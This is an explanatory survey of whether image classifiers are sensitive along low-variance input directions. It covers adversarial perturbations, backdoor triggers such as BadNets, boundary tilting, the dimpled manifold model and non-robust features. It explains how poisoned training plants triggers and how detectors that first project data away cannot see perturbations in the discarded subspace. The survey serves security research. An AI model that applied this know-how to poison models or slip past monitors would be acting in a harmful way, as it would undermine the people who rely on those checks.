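# Low-variance input directions as carriers of adversarial perturbations and backdoor triggers

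## Variance, projection and the two kinds of attack

Low-variance directions are directions in a model's input space along which ordinary data hardly change. In photographs, overall brightness varies widely between pictures, while the difference between two adjacent pixels usually stays close to zero. Researchers in machine-learning security ask whether classifiers (models that assign each input to one of several labels) are highly sensitive to changes along these directions, and whether an attacker can use them to carry a signal that changes the label. The question also matters to defenders, because a common way to simplify data is to discard these directions.

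### Measuring how data vary

A computer stores a greyscale image as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per pixel. Each entry is one dimension, so a 28 by 28 image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 3,072 dimensions. A direction in such a space specifies how to change many pixels at once, raising some and lowering others in fixed proportions. If v is a direction of length 1, a step of length α along v changes the input x to x + αv.

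Multiplying an image by v entry by entry and adding up the products gives one number per image, and the variance of these numbers is the variance of the data along v. For any unit direction v, this variance equals vᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the individual pixels, and the other entries measure how much each pair of pixels varies together.

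Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9. The variance is 1.9 along (1, 1)/√2, the direction in which both pixels brighten or darken together, and 0.1 along (1, −1)/√2, the direction in which one brightens as the other darkens. These two directions are the principal components of the data. They are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ, and the variances along them are the eigenvalues. The first component accounts for 1.9 of the total variance of 2, so its explained variance is 95%. Principal component analysis finds such directions for thousands of pixels and ranks them from highest variance to lowest.

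The length of a step can be measured in standard deviations of the data along its direction. The standard deviation along (1, −1)/√2 is √0.1, about 0.32, so a step of length 1 covers 3.2 standard deviations there. The same step along (1, 1)/√2 covers only 0.73. The Mahalanobis norm, √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), extends this measure to any direction, and for steps of equal length it is largest where the data vary least. Whitening multiplies every input by Σ^(−1/2), which stretches the low-variance directions and shrinks the high-variance ones until the variance is 1 in every direction. A step's ordinary length after whitening equals its Mahalanobis norm before whitening. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, build their analysis on this norm. They remark at one point that it grows along directions in which the data already vary, but their formula gives the opposite.

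A low-variance direction can still carry the information that separates the classes, because principal component analysis ignores the labels. In the two-pixel example, suppose the data come from two equally common classes, centred half a unit either side of zero along (1, −1)/√2, each with the covariance above. Pooling the classes raises the variance along that direction from 0.1 to 0.35, still far below the 1.9 along the leading component. Yet the best classifier uses that direction alone. Seddik and Seddik give its accuracy as Φ(S), where S is the Mahalanobis norm of the class centre and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here S is 1.58, so the accuracy is about 94%. A classifier given only the leading component, which has 84% of the pooled variance, would do no better than chance. The example also shows why it matters whether Σ describes the spread within one class, as in much of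 the theory, or the spread of a whole training set, as in most practical uses of principal components.

### Why images have so many nearly flat directions

Neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to have similar values, so images vary little along a direction that alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next. The input space of large images has far more of these fine-grained directions than broad ones. In MNIST, an extreme case, the pixels near the border are always zero, so their variance is zero, the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse, and any change to those pixels has infinite Mahalanobis norm.

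In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) note that other standard datasets usually have no pixel that stays dark in every image, but they found directions of very low variance in CIFAR-10 and in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They also argue that the proportion of low-variance directions grows with image resolution. This is plausible because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, though they do not present it as a measured result.

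This thinness can also be described by counting the ways a single image can change. AI Village's *Dimensionality and Adversarial Examples*, an explainer for hackers, suggests that a handwritten 8 has perhaps 7 to 10 independent ways of changing slightly while remaining an 8, such as shifting, rotating, or having its upper loop enlarged. This informal count is far smaller than the image's 784 dimensions. On this view, the eights form a thin curved surface, or manifold. A change that stays within the surface is called on-manifold, and one that leaves it is called off-manifold. Aparne, Banburski and Poggio (2022) based a defence on the hypothesis that adversarial images lie outside the surface of natural ones.

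A perturbation can leave the data manifold without following a low-variance direction. Principal component analysis in effect fits a single ellipsoid with straight axes to the whole dataset, whereas a manifold can bend. For example, points spread evenly around a circle have the same variance in every direction of the plane, so no direction has low variance, but a step straight outwards from any point leaves the circle. Evidence that an attack goes off the manifold therefore does not by itself show that it uses the last principal components.

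### Adversarial perturbations and backdoor triggers

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ that an attacker computes and adds to an input x of an already trained model, without changing the model itself. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this evasion in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The attacker looks for a δ of length at most ε that makes the model give x + δ a wrong label, or one particular wrong label in a targeted attack. The limit ε stands in for the requirement that a person should still see the original image.

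An attacker with full knowledge of the model can compute the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest, and step along it. An attacker who knows less can query the model and observe its answers, or compute δ on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. NIST classes adaptive attacks, whose designers also know the defence, as full-knowledge attacks. Researchers measure an attack's success by the share of test inputs that change label within the limit on δ, or by the typical length of the δ needed to change the label, with a shorter length indicating a more vulnerable model.

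A backdoor attacker must act twice, first to plant the trigger during training and then to add it to inputs at test time. Gu and colleagues published BadNets, which NIST identifies as the first such attack, in 2017. They added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a target class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. NIST describes backdoor poisoning as the only attack in the literature that needs control of both training and test data. An attacker who trains the model on a customer's behalf can instead alter the weights or the training code. Clean-label attacks leave the labels unchanged but need more poisoned examples.

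Theoretical work usually models the trigger as a vector αv, where v is a unit direction and α is the trigger's strength. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, let the strength differ between training and use. For example, a sticker on a stop sign is limited in size, but the attacker can put a stronger version of it into the training data.

Backdoor attacks are measured by clean accuracy, the share of untouched inputs that the model classifies correctly, and attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the target label. The attacker wants both to be high, since a fall in clean accuracy would reveal the attack. A high success rate also has to be compared with the rate on a clean model, because if v happens to point from one class towards the other, adding it will also fool an unpoisoned classifier. Seddik and Seddik do not count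 that as a backdoor.

The poison fraction ρ is one measure of the attacker's effort. Flynn and colleagues express it as a share of the whole training set, while Seddik and Seddik express it as a share of the one class that the attacker alters. With two classes of equal size, 5% of the whole set is 10% of the altered class.

The two kinds of attack are less distinct than their definitions suggest. NIST describes universal perturbations, which are single patterns that cause errors when added to most images. They look just like triggers when used, but the attacker finds them in the finished model instead of planting them.

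### What a projection hides

A projection P is a linear map that keeps the part of an input lying in a chosen subspace and discards the rest. Engineers often choose the subspace spanned by the leading principal components. In the two-pixel example, keeping only the direction (1, 1)/√2 replaces both values with their average, so (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0.7, 0.7).

Suppose that a system receives only Px, and let g stand for everything it then computes. Suppose also that the attacker's change lies wholly in the discarded subspace, which means that Pδ = 0. Because P is linear,

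P(x + δ) = Px + Pδ = Px, and therefore g(P(x + δ)) = g(Px).

The output on the altered input equals the output on the original. This holds for any g, whether a linear rule or a network with hundreds of layers, and for δ of any length, provided that δ reaches the projection unchanged. If software clips pixel values to the permitted range after the attacker adds δ, the resulting change differs from δ and will generally have a component in the subspace that P keeps.

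No δ in the discarded subspace can change the output of a classifier behind P. If the training images also pass through P, the classifier cannot learn a trigger there, because the projection makes a poisoned image identical to a clean image with a wrong label. The poisoning then adds only some label noise. Seddik and Seddik prove a related result for a single artificial neuron with a squared term, noting that "a feature orthogonal to the trigger cannot detect it". If the direction that the neuron squares is perpendicular to the trigger, training gives the squared term zero weight.

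The projection protects only against the part of a perturbation δ that lies in the discarded subspace, because it leaves Pδ intact. An attacker who knows P can therefore choose a perturbation of the maximum allowed size that lies entirely in the retained subspace.

By the same algebra, a detector that receives only the output of P cannot detect a perturbation that P removes. Many monitoring schemes reduce the data before looking for anomalies, while the classifier they protect still receives the full input. Adding δ = (1, −1) to the image (0.8, 0.6) gives (1.8, −0.4). In the full space, that point lies 4.9 standard deviations from the centre along (1, −1)/√2, and a detector measuring Mahalanobis distance there would flag it. After projection, it is (0.7, 0.7), the same as the projection of the original image. Tuning the detector's threshold or training it further cannot help, because the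 projection has already removed the information it would need.

A detector's blind spot is a vulnerability only if the model it guards is sensitive to some perturbation within it. If that model is a linear classifier with weights w that receives the full input, a perturbation δ changes its score by w·δ. The identity does not determine the size of this change, which may be zero or very large.

The same algebra applies when a detector uses a network's internal activations instead of the input pixels, with the activations in place of x. The attacker's task is harder there because he can change the activations only through the input. Tanay and colleagues report that small changes to the image usually cannot shift the activations along low-variance directions in a network's higher layers.

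### Existence, training and use

Discussions of low-variance directions often conflate three claims that need quite different evidence: that a vulnerable model can exist, that ordinary training produces one, and that attackers exploit the vulnerability.

A model can provably be accurate and still be very sensitive to changes along a direction in which natural images don't vary. Tanay and colleagues take a linear classifier with weights w and a direction u for which u·x = 0 on every natural image x. They replace w with w + ku, which is called boundary tilting. The score of a natural image is still w·x, so no prediction changes, but a step of length ε along u now shifts the score by an additional kε, and k can be arbitrarily large. They applied the same idea to a neural network by editing its first-layer weights. Both models were made sensitive on purpose, so they don't show what a network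 would learn without such edits.

Showing that ordinary training yields such models requires measuring networks trained in the usual way on clean data. Backdoor experiments only partly meet this requirement, because they use an ordinary training procedure on poisoned data. A network that readily learns a low-variance trigger from poisoned examples might not be sensitive in that direction if trained without them.

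There are few documented cases of real-world attacks. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. Researchers have defeated malware detectors and an email filter by more technical means, but NIST adds that these demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild. None of these cases involved a calculated step along a low-variance direction. However, they all concern evasion, and victims are least likely to report well-made imperceptible attacks, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence that such attacks are not used than it would otherwise be.

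Most of the theoretical dispute is about the middle claim, which concerns what training produces. On one account, a classifier is sensitive along directions in which the data hardly vary, because the training examples do little to constrain its weights there. On the other, which NIST mentions as a possible explanation of adversarial examples, the classifier is sensitive along the features it uses to tell the classes apart, regardless of how much the data vary along them. These features predict the label well, but a small change to the input can disrupt them.

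## The view that sensitivity sits where the data hardly vary

Training constrains a classifier only through the scores it gives to the training examples. If the examples do not vary along some direction, the weights along it do not affect those scores and can be large or small without changing the training error. On this view, classifiers are sensitive along low-variance directions because training never corrected their response there. Whether ordinary training produces such classifiers depends on the training method, and the evidence from deep networks is mixed.

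### Tilting a boundary without losing accuracy

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin worked out how far a linear boundary can tilt without changing its predictions on the data. Two years later, Tanay and colleagues built tilted classifiers on purpose.

A linear classifier with weights w and offset b classifies an input x by the sign of w·x + b. The shortest step from x to the boundary runs along w and has length |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. Tilting the boundary replaces w with w' = w + ku, where u is a unit vector, here perpendicular to w, and u·x = 0 for every x in the data.

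No prediction changes, but the weight vector becomes longer, because ‖w'‖ = √(‖w‖² + k²). The distance from x to the boundary is now |w·x + b| / √(‖w‖² + k²), which shrinks towards zero as k grows. If the data do vary slightly along u, the tilt adds a term k(u·x) to the score, and the standard deviation of this term is k times that of the data along u. Most predictions stay the same as long as the term's standard deviation is small compared with the typical score.

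Suppose two classes have means at +1 and −1 on the first axis, with a standard deviation of 0.3. On the second axis, both have mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.001. A linear classifier with weights w = (1, 0) labels Φ(1/0.3), or 99.96%, of inputs correctly, and each class mean is at distance 1 from the boundary. A tilt with k = 100 changes the weights to w' = (1, 100). This raises the within-class standard deviation of the score from 0.3 to √(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.316, so accuracy falls to 99.92%, or about eight errors in 10,000 test examples instead of four. But the distance from each class mean to the boundary falls from 1 to about 0.01.

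This step of 0.01 runs almost exactly along the second axis and covers ten standard deviations of the data in that direction. Before the tilt, the step needed was a hundred times longer but covered only 3.3 standard deviations along the first axis. The tilt has made the attack much smaller in pixel terms but much more unusual relative to the data.

In two dimensions, random noise a little longer than 0.01 would often cross the tilted boundary too, but in thousands of dimensions a random step has only a tiny component along u. Tanay and Griffin use this to explain how a boundary can pass close to every image while the classifier still withstands random noise.

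They describe the tilt by its angle. For centred Gaussian data, let r be the standard deviation along u divided by the standard deviation along the untilted weights. Turning the boundary from an angle θ₁ to an angle θ₂ then changes the predictions on a share

(1/π) [arctan(r tan θ₂) − arctan(r tan θ₁)]

of the data. In their example r is one thousandth, and turning the boundary from 9° to 81° changes 0.2% of predictions. As a measure of vulnerability they take the angle between a classifier's weights and the line joining the two class means. At 0°, an attacker has to move an average image halfway to the other class. Near 90°, a tiny step is enough. The tilted classifier in the two-axis example sits at 89.4°.

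### When a trained linear classifier tilts

To see whether training ever does this by itself, Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines, linear classifiers that maximise the gap between two classes. A parameter C sets the penalty on training errors relative to the penalty on large weights, so a low C means strong regularisation.

Their first task used artificial images in which the left half was random noise and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half, so moving an image across its decision boundary meant turning the right half grey, as a person would expect. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no rule can classify better than chance. With regularisation, the classifier's weight vector stayed within 3° of the line between the class means. Without regularisation, it turned 87° away from that line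 to fit every noisy image, and barely visible changes could then fool the classifier.

On MNIST they separated 3s from 7s at seven values of C between 0.00001 and 10. The angle rose from 4° at the strongest regularisation to 83° at the weakest. Test error was lowest at C = 0.01. From C = 0.1 upwards, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the weights began to shift onto low-variance components. Ordinary training therefore tilted the boundary, but only while overfitting, at settings that a practitioner who checks test error would avoid.

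Even the least regularised classifier put no weight on the roughly 145 of 784 directions in which the digits do not vary at all. Weight in those directions cannot help to fit a training example, and the support vector machine's objective penalises all weight. This counts against the simplest version of the view, according to which a classifier should be most sensitive in the directions where the data vary least.

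Extra unused dimensions are not enough to make a classifier vulnerable to fainter adversarial perturbations. Tanay and Griffin enlarged images of digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels by interpolation and added a little noise. The error rate stayed at 2.7%, and the perturbations needed to fool the classifier looked no fainter than before.

When Tanay and Griffin whitened the data first, regularisation no longer protected the classifier, because the penalty on large weights no longer discouraged the use of low-variance directions. They tuned C for the best performance and reached a test error of 1.5%, but the boundary had turned 90° in the original pixel space, and a step of about 10⁻¹⁸ changed the label. Rounding errors had left a trace of variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening magnified it. Tanay and Griffin note that practitioners sometimes set a minimum variance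 before rescaling, which would prevent this.

### Attacks that leave the true label alone

A boundary close to the data is a fault only if crossing it leaves the correct label unchanged. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) formalize this condition in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*. In their model, a linear score with weights w* determines the true labels, and training produces the weights ŵ. They call a perturbation δ "consistent" if w*·δ = 0, which leaves the true label unchanged. The perturbation succeeds if adding it to x reverses the sign of ŵ·x.

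The attacker can then exploit only ŵ⊥, the part of ŵ perpendicular to w*. A label-preserving attack of length at most ε exists exactly when ε‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |ŵ·x|. For centred Gaussian data with covariance Σ, the score ŵ·x has variance ŵᵀΣŵ, so the share of inputs open to such an attack is

2Φ(ε‖ŵ⊥‖ / √(ŵᵀΣŵ)) − 1.

The covariance Σ appears only in the denominator, so an error in ŵ along a low-variance direction lengthens ŵ⊥ as much as an equal error elsewhere but hardly raises the denominator. Suppose w* = (1, 0) and ŵ = (1, 100), with variance 1 along the first axis and ε = 0.01. If the variance along the second axis is one millionth, 68% of inputs are open to attack, but ŵ would look accurate on clean test data because the two classifiers disagree on only 3% of clean inputs. If that variance is also 1, fewer than 1% of inputs are open to attack at this ε, but ŵ is scarcely better than guessing,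 which a test on clean data would immediately show.

The same formula shows that label-preserving attacks do not require low-variance directions. Vilucchio and colleagues also consider data with equal variance in every direction. If ŵ and w* have a correlation of 0.9 in 3,072 dimensions, 98% of such inputs have a label-preserving perturbation one tenth as long as a typical input. This share tends to 100% as the dimension grows, unless the correlation is perfect, because many small errors in the weights add up. A shortage of training data alone can cause such errors, so a label-preserving attack does not show that the classifier has tilted towards a low-variance direction. In the same analysis, extra parameters can improve robustness overall while making particular inputs more vulnerable.

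### Weights that gradient descent never changes

Support vector machines put no weight on completely flat directions, but neural networks start training with random weights in every direction. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that in a simple case some of those random weights remain for good. Their network has a single hidden layer of m neurons:

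N(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x).

Each neuron applies a ReLU to wᵢ·x, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The sign of N(x) gives the class. The output weights aᵢ are randomly set to +1/√m or −1/√m, and training changes only the vectors wᵢ. The d entries of each wᵢ start as random numbers with variance 1/d, a standard choice. The training inputs all lie in a linear subspace P, and ℓ is the number of dimensions perpendicular to it.

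For an input x with label y = ±1, training lowers a loss L(yN(x)). By the chain rule, the gradient of this loss with respect to wᵢ is

L′(yN(x)) · y · aᵢ · 1[wᵢ·x > 0] · x,

where the bracket equals 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. Everything before the final x is a single number, so gradient descent changes wᵢ by a multiple of x. A batch of examples changes it by a sum of such multiples. Since every training input lies in P, so does the sum, and the update has no component perpendicular to P. The same reasoning applies at the next step, whatever values the weights have by then. When training ends, the perpendicular part of each wᵢ is still the random vector it was at the start.

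These leftovers have no effect on clean inputs, which have no component perpendicular to P, but they do matter once an attacker adds a perturbation z that has one. Each leftover vector has ℓ random entries of variance 1/d, so its squared length is about ℓ/d. If q neurons are active at x, the perpendicular part of the network's gradient is a sum of q such vectors, each multiplied by ±1/√m. Because the vectors are independent, their squared lengths approximately add, so the squared length of the sum is about qℓ/(md). Melamed and colleagues prove that the length is at least √(qℓ/(2md)) with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the initial weights. With half the neurons active and half the dimensions unused, this lower bound is about 0.35, however long the training lasts.

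A large gradient does not guarantee a successful attack, because neurons switch on and off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct one. For an input in the positive class, they add up the leftover vectors of all neurons with negative output weights and subtract those of all neurons with positive ones. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a step along this sum raises the input to every negative neuron and lowers the input to every positive one. The label flips within a distance of

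8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/q′) · √(d/ℓ),

where q′ counts the active neurons whose output weight opposes the current label. One direction serves for every input in P, with the sign reversed for the other class.

In high dimensions such a step is short compared with the input. An input whose entries are around 1 has length √d, while training nearly stops once the output on the hardest examples reaches the order of (log d)². The perturbation needed for those examples therefore grows far more slowly with d than the input's length does.

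The guarantee is much weaker at practical sizes. The theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) ln(m²d). For images with 3,072 dimensions, as in CIFAR-10, this permits at most eight hidden neurons even if nearly every dimension is unused. Melamed and colleagues attribute the condition to their proof technique. The bound on the perturbation's length is also large. With half the dimensions unused and q′ equal to a quarter of m, it is 64 times the network's output, whereas an input with entries around 1 has a length of 55. A far shorter perturbation may suffice, but the theorem does not establish that.

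### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

If leftover initial weights cause the sensitivity, shrinking them should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues show that if the initial weights have standard deviation β, the perpendicular gradient is at most β√(2qℓ/m), with the same high probability. Reducing the initial variance from 1/d to 1/(2d²) lowers this bound to 1/√d. An attacker relying on such a gradient would need a step roughly as long as the input.

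L2 regularisation, or weight decay, has a similar effect. It adds a penalty of ½λ‖w‖² to the loss, which multiplies the leftover vectors by 1 − ηλ at every step of size η. After T steps, a fraction (1 − ηλ)^T remains.

How much weight decay helps in practice depends on the learning rate η, the decay coefficient λ and the number of training steps. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, trained an MNIST classifier with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001 for about 12,000 steps. By the formula, that removes only about 1% of the leftover weight. At those settings, it would take about 3.7 million steps to reach the level at which Melamed and colleagues obtain their bound of 1/√d. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it would take about 74,000.

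Melamed and colleagues also tested both remedies on networks that their proof does not cover. They trained a five-layer network on seven points along a line in the plane, and its decision boundary passed close to the points on either side of the line. When they divided the initial weights by three, or added weight decay, the boundary crossed the line almost at right angles.

They also trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components, and attacked 200 of the digits. As they reduced the initial weights of the first layer, both unrestricted attacks and attacks confined to the discarded subspace needed larger perturbations. Attacks within the 32 retained components hardly changed. This is the most direct evidence for the view, because they varied the initial weights themselves. However, the projection had removed all variance outside the 32 components, so the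 theorem's assumption about the data held by construction.

MNIST meets that assumption exactly, because some of its pixels, such as those in the corners, are zero in every training image. In a fully connected network that receives the raw pixels, the first-layer weights attached to these pixels get no gradient from the data. In most other cases the variance is small but not zero. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 principal components hold 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10, which leaves 5% spread over the other 2,856.

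When a linear model is trained by gradient descent on half the mean squared error, training can end before correcting the weight along a direction in which the data vary only slightly. If centred data have variance s² along a principal component, each step with learning rate η multiplies the gap between the current weight and the best-fitting one by 1 − ηs². With η = 0.1 and a variance of one millionth, 99% of the initial gap remains after 100,000 steps, whereas with a variance of 0.01 practically none does. Longer training does not always remove the sensitivity, because the best-fitting weight may itself be large, as it was in the overfitted support vector machines.

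### The dimpled manifold model

Natural images do not lie in a flat subspace, and Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem. Shamir and colleagues had already proposed an informal model for the curved case.

The dimpled manifold paper illustrates its model with a horizontal sheet of images at half height in a cube, with clusters of two classes scattered across it. The decision boundary lies almost flat against the sheet, dipping just below the clusters of one class and rising just above those of the other, rather than cutting down through the sheet like a set of vertical walls, as one might expect. Every image is therefore a short distance from the boundary, which lies just above or below it. The step across looks like noise because it does not lead towards images of the other class.

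They give an intuitive argument for why training should produce this shape. Each misclassified example pushes the boundary past itself, mostly at right angles to the sheet. If the score changes steeply in that direction, the network can separate neighbouring clusters with shallow dimples instead of sharp turns.

In the theorem of Melamed and colleagues, sensitivity off the data is left over from the initial weights, whereas in the dimpled model, training builds it up because this sensitivity makes the classes easier to separate. The two accounts are compatible because a sheet at half height does not pass through the origin. Every example on it therefore has a component perpendicular to the sheet, and gradient descent can change the weights in that direction.

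In an undated revision of *The Dimpled Manifold Model*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel divide training into a fast phase, in which the boundary moves close to the data, and a slower one, in which it forms dimples. They plotted this process in two- and three-dimensional examples. For a deep network on CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further. A shrinking distance is also compatible with other accounts, because it doesn't show in which direction the boundary lies.

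Their synthetic experiments do measure direction. They generated data from 128 underlying variables, mapped them into 3,072 dimensions, and trained fully connected networks to separate two classes. They then took one gradient step towards the opposite class and divided the step's length by the length of its component along the local data manifold. For a random direction this ratio would be about 4.9. It was 33 when they curved the manifold with trigonometric functions and 18 when they used polynomials. In both cases the networks were much more sensitive to directions leading off the manifold than to directions along it.

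With a purely linear map, the ratio was 1.0001. The part of the step outside the subspace was less than 2% as long as the part within it. This does not contradict the bound of Melamed and colleagues, which concerns the absolute size of the gradient outside the subspace, not its share of the total. The network was also trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately, so its updates need not stay in the subspace as those of plain gradient descent do. Still, in that experiment any remaining sensitivity outside the subspace was negligible compared with the sensitivity along directions the data use.

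For real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it. They attacked image classifiers in repeated gradient steps, first without restriction, then only along the approximate manifold, and then only perpendicular to it. Their third dataset, ImageNet, is a large collection of photographs.

| Dataset | Input dimensions | Manifold dimensions | Mean attack length, unrestricted | On-manifold only | Off-manifold only | On-manifold ÷ unrestricted | Same ratio if the gradient pointed at random |
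|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 1.01 | 3.68 | 1.05 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 0.30 | 1.87 | 0.305 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 0.149 | 0.849 | 0.152 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Attacks restricted to directions off the manifold need barely larger perturbations than unrestricted attacks, while attacks restricted to directions along it need perturbations four to six times as large. Shamir and colleagues take this as support for their model, but the manifold has so few dimensions that attacks restricted to it would need larger perturbations even if the network were equally sensitive in all directions. The last column gives the ratio to expect if the gradient pointed in a random direction and the score changed linearly. The measured ratio is higher than this only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and ImageNet, the network is more sensitive to the average direction along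 the manifold than to the average direction off it.

They also split unrestricted perturbations into two parts and found that the on-manifold part produced 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in score on the three datasets, compared with about 2%, 4% and 2% for a random direction. They report that the perturbations on MNIST were less perpendicular to the manifold than random vectors would be, and suggest that this is because a linear classifier can separate the digits well.

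The autoencoders also approximate the manifold only roughly. The average distance between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction was 7.88, about 26 times the length of the unrestricted attack. On ImageNet, the reconstruction error was 260 times the length of the attack. Errors this large suggest that the autoencoders missed many ways real images vary, so some of the perturbation counted as off-manifold may lie along the true manifold. The strongest evidence for the dimpled model therefore comes from artificial curved data, where Shamir and colleagues knew the manifold exactly.

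The attacks restricted to the manifold coloured an aeroplane and shortened its wings to make it resemble a bird, or closed the top of a 7 to make a 9, while the off-manifold attacks looked like faint noise around the object. In their revision, Shamir and colleagues connect this difference with the rival account, in which a classifier is sensitive to whatever features it has learned to use. They suggest that the off-manifold directions correspond to features that people overlook, and regard the two accounts as complementary. But if those directions help to predict the label, a network's sensitivity to them could be learned from the data, not just left uncorrected by it.

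## The view that sensitivity follows the features a classifier uses

Training strengthens a classifier's response to whatever predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. If a classifier relies on such a pattern, an attacker who adds or removes it can change the prediction. On this view, classifiers are vulnerable to changes along the directions that help them classify. Changes along directions that carry no information about the label have little effect, because relying on those directions would not improve the classifier's performance in training.

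Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, state the argument in terms of features, which are functions f that assign a number to each input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if this average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for every input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

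Their simplest classifier adds up features with weights w_f, and training minimises −E[y·Σ w_f f(x)], where E is the average over the data. The derivative of this loss with respect to w_f is −E[y·f(x)], so gradient descent raises each weight in proportion to the feature's usefulness, whether or not the feature is robust. If a feature is uncorrelated with the label, the derivative is zero and the weight keeps its initial value. The argument is therefore compatible with the leftover random weights that Melamed and colleagues studied, but in this model training adds sensitivity only along useful features.

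### Directions that move class scores

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, looked for the directions that trained image networks use by examining how the decision boundary curves. For a class such as "frog", they took images of other classes and pushed each one to the boundary with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. There they computed the matrix of second derivatives of the difference between the frog score and the competing class's score. They averaged these matrices over many images and ranked the eigenvectors of the average by how sharply the boundary curves along them.

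A large enough step along a direction of strong positive curvature, forwards or backwards, moved most images into the frog class. For example, a deer image with faint diamond-shaped stripes was classified as a frog. Steps along directions of strong negative curvature moved frog images out of the class, and steps along nearly flat directions hardly changed any score over a wide range of step lengths.

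They then projected training and test images onto the most curved directions for each class and measured accuracy as they added more directions. They tested several networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In many cases, a fairly small number of curved directions determined most of the network's decisions, and the flattest directions contributed little. When they split adversarial perturbations from several attacks in the same way, the subspaces most useful for classification also contained the largest share of the perturbations' length.

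DeepFool also needed long perturbations when confined to the less useful subspaces, where the projected images were unrecognisable. It needed only short ones in subspaces where a person could make out the object. Part of this relation is automatic, because adding directions to a subspace captures more of every image and also gives the attacker more choice.

These results count against the idea that networks are fragile mainly along directions they do not use to classify. However, averaging over images favours directions that matter for many images, and could hide sensitivity whose direction varies between images. Jetley and colleagues also ranked directions by the network's response, not by the variance of the data, so a highly ranked direction could have high or low variance.

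They argue that removing the exploited directions must reduce accuracy, and that the remaining directions can still be exploited. To illustrate, they shrank 2,000 ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again before passing them to AlexNet, an early deep image network. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.1%. DeepFool perturbations computed without the resizing step changed every label when the images were not resized, but only 42% when they were. When they made the same perturbations ten times longer, 88% of labels changed despite the resizing, although the perturbations were still less than 2% as long as the images. They also report that an attack computed within the space left after resizing was as effective as the original attack on the original network.

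### Training on images with the wrong labels

If adversarial perturbations consist of features that predict the label, a new network should be able to learn from the perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by building a training set in which every label looked wrong. For each CIFAR-10 image, they chose a target class and computed a perturbation of length at most 0.5 that made an ordinary trained network assign the image to that class. They then labeled the perturbed image with the target class, so a picture of a cat with an invisible perturbation might be labeled "dog".

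In one version they drew the target class at random, so the visible content of an image gave almost no information about its label. In the other they always used the next class on the list, so the visible content consistently indicated the wrong label. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary test images with correct labels. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet categories into nine kinds of animal.

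| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet | CIFAR-10, perturbations from a robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | – |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% | 25.2% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% | 5.8% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the result would be hard to explain if the perturbations lay only along idle directions. A network might well learn to respond to such a direction, since it predicts the label in the new training set. But clean test images do not differ by class along that direction, so the response could not help to classify them. At least part of each perturbation must therefore lie along directions in which the original classes differ.

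One objection is that the perturbations might also have shifted visible features slightly towards the target class. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, who found that such leakage can account for a small amount of accuracy in the random version. It cannot easily explain the 43.7% accuracy in the next-class version, where the visible features mostly favour a wrong answer. As a further check, the last column of the table gives results for perturbations from an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on adversarial examples computed during training. Such a network relies less on non-robust features. Networks trained on next-class images made with these perturbations gave the correct label for only 5.8% of test images. For 65.5%, they gave the next class on the list, as they would if they had learned from the visible content.

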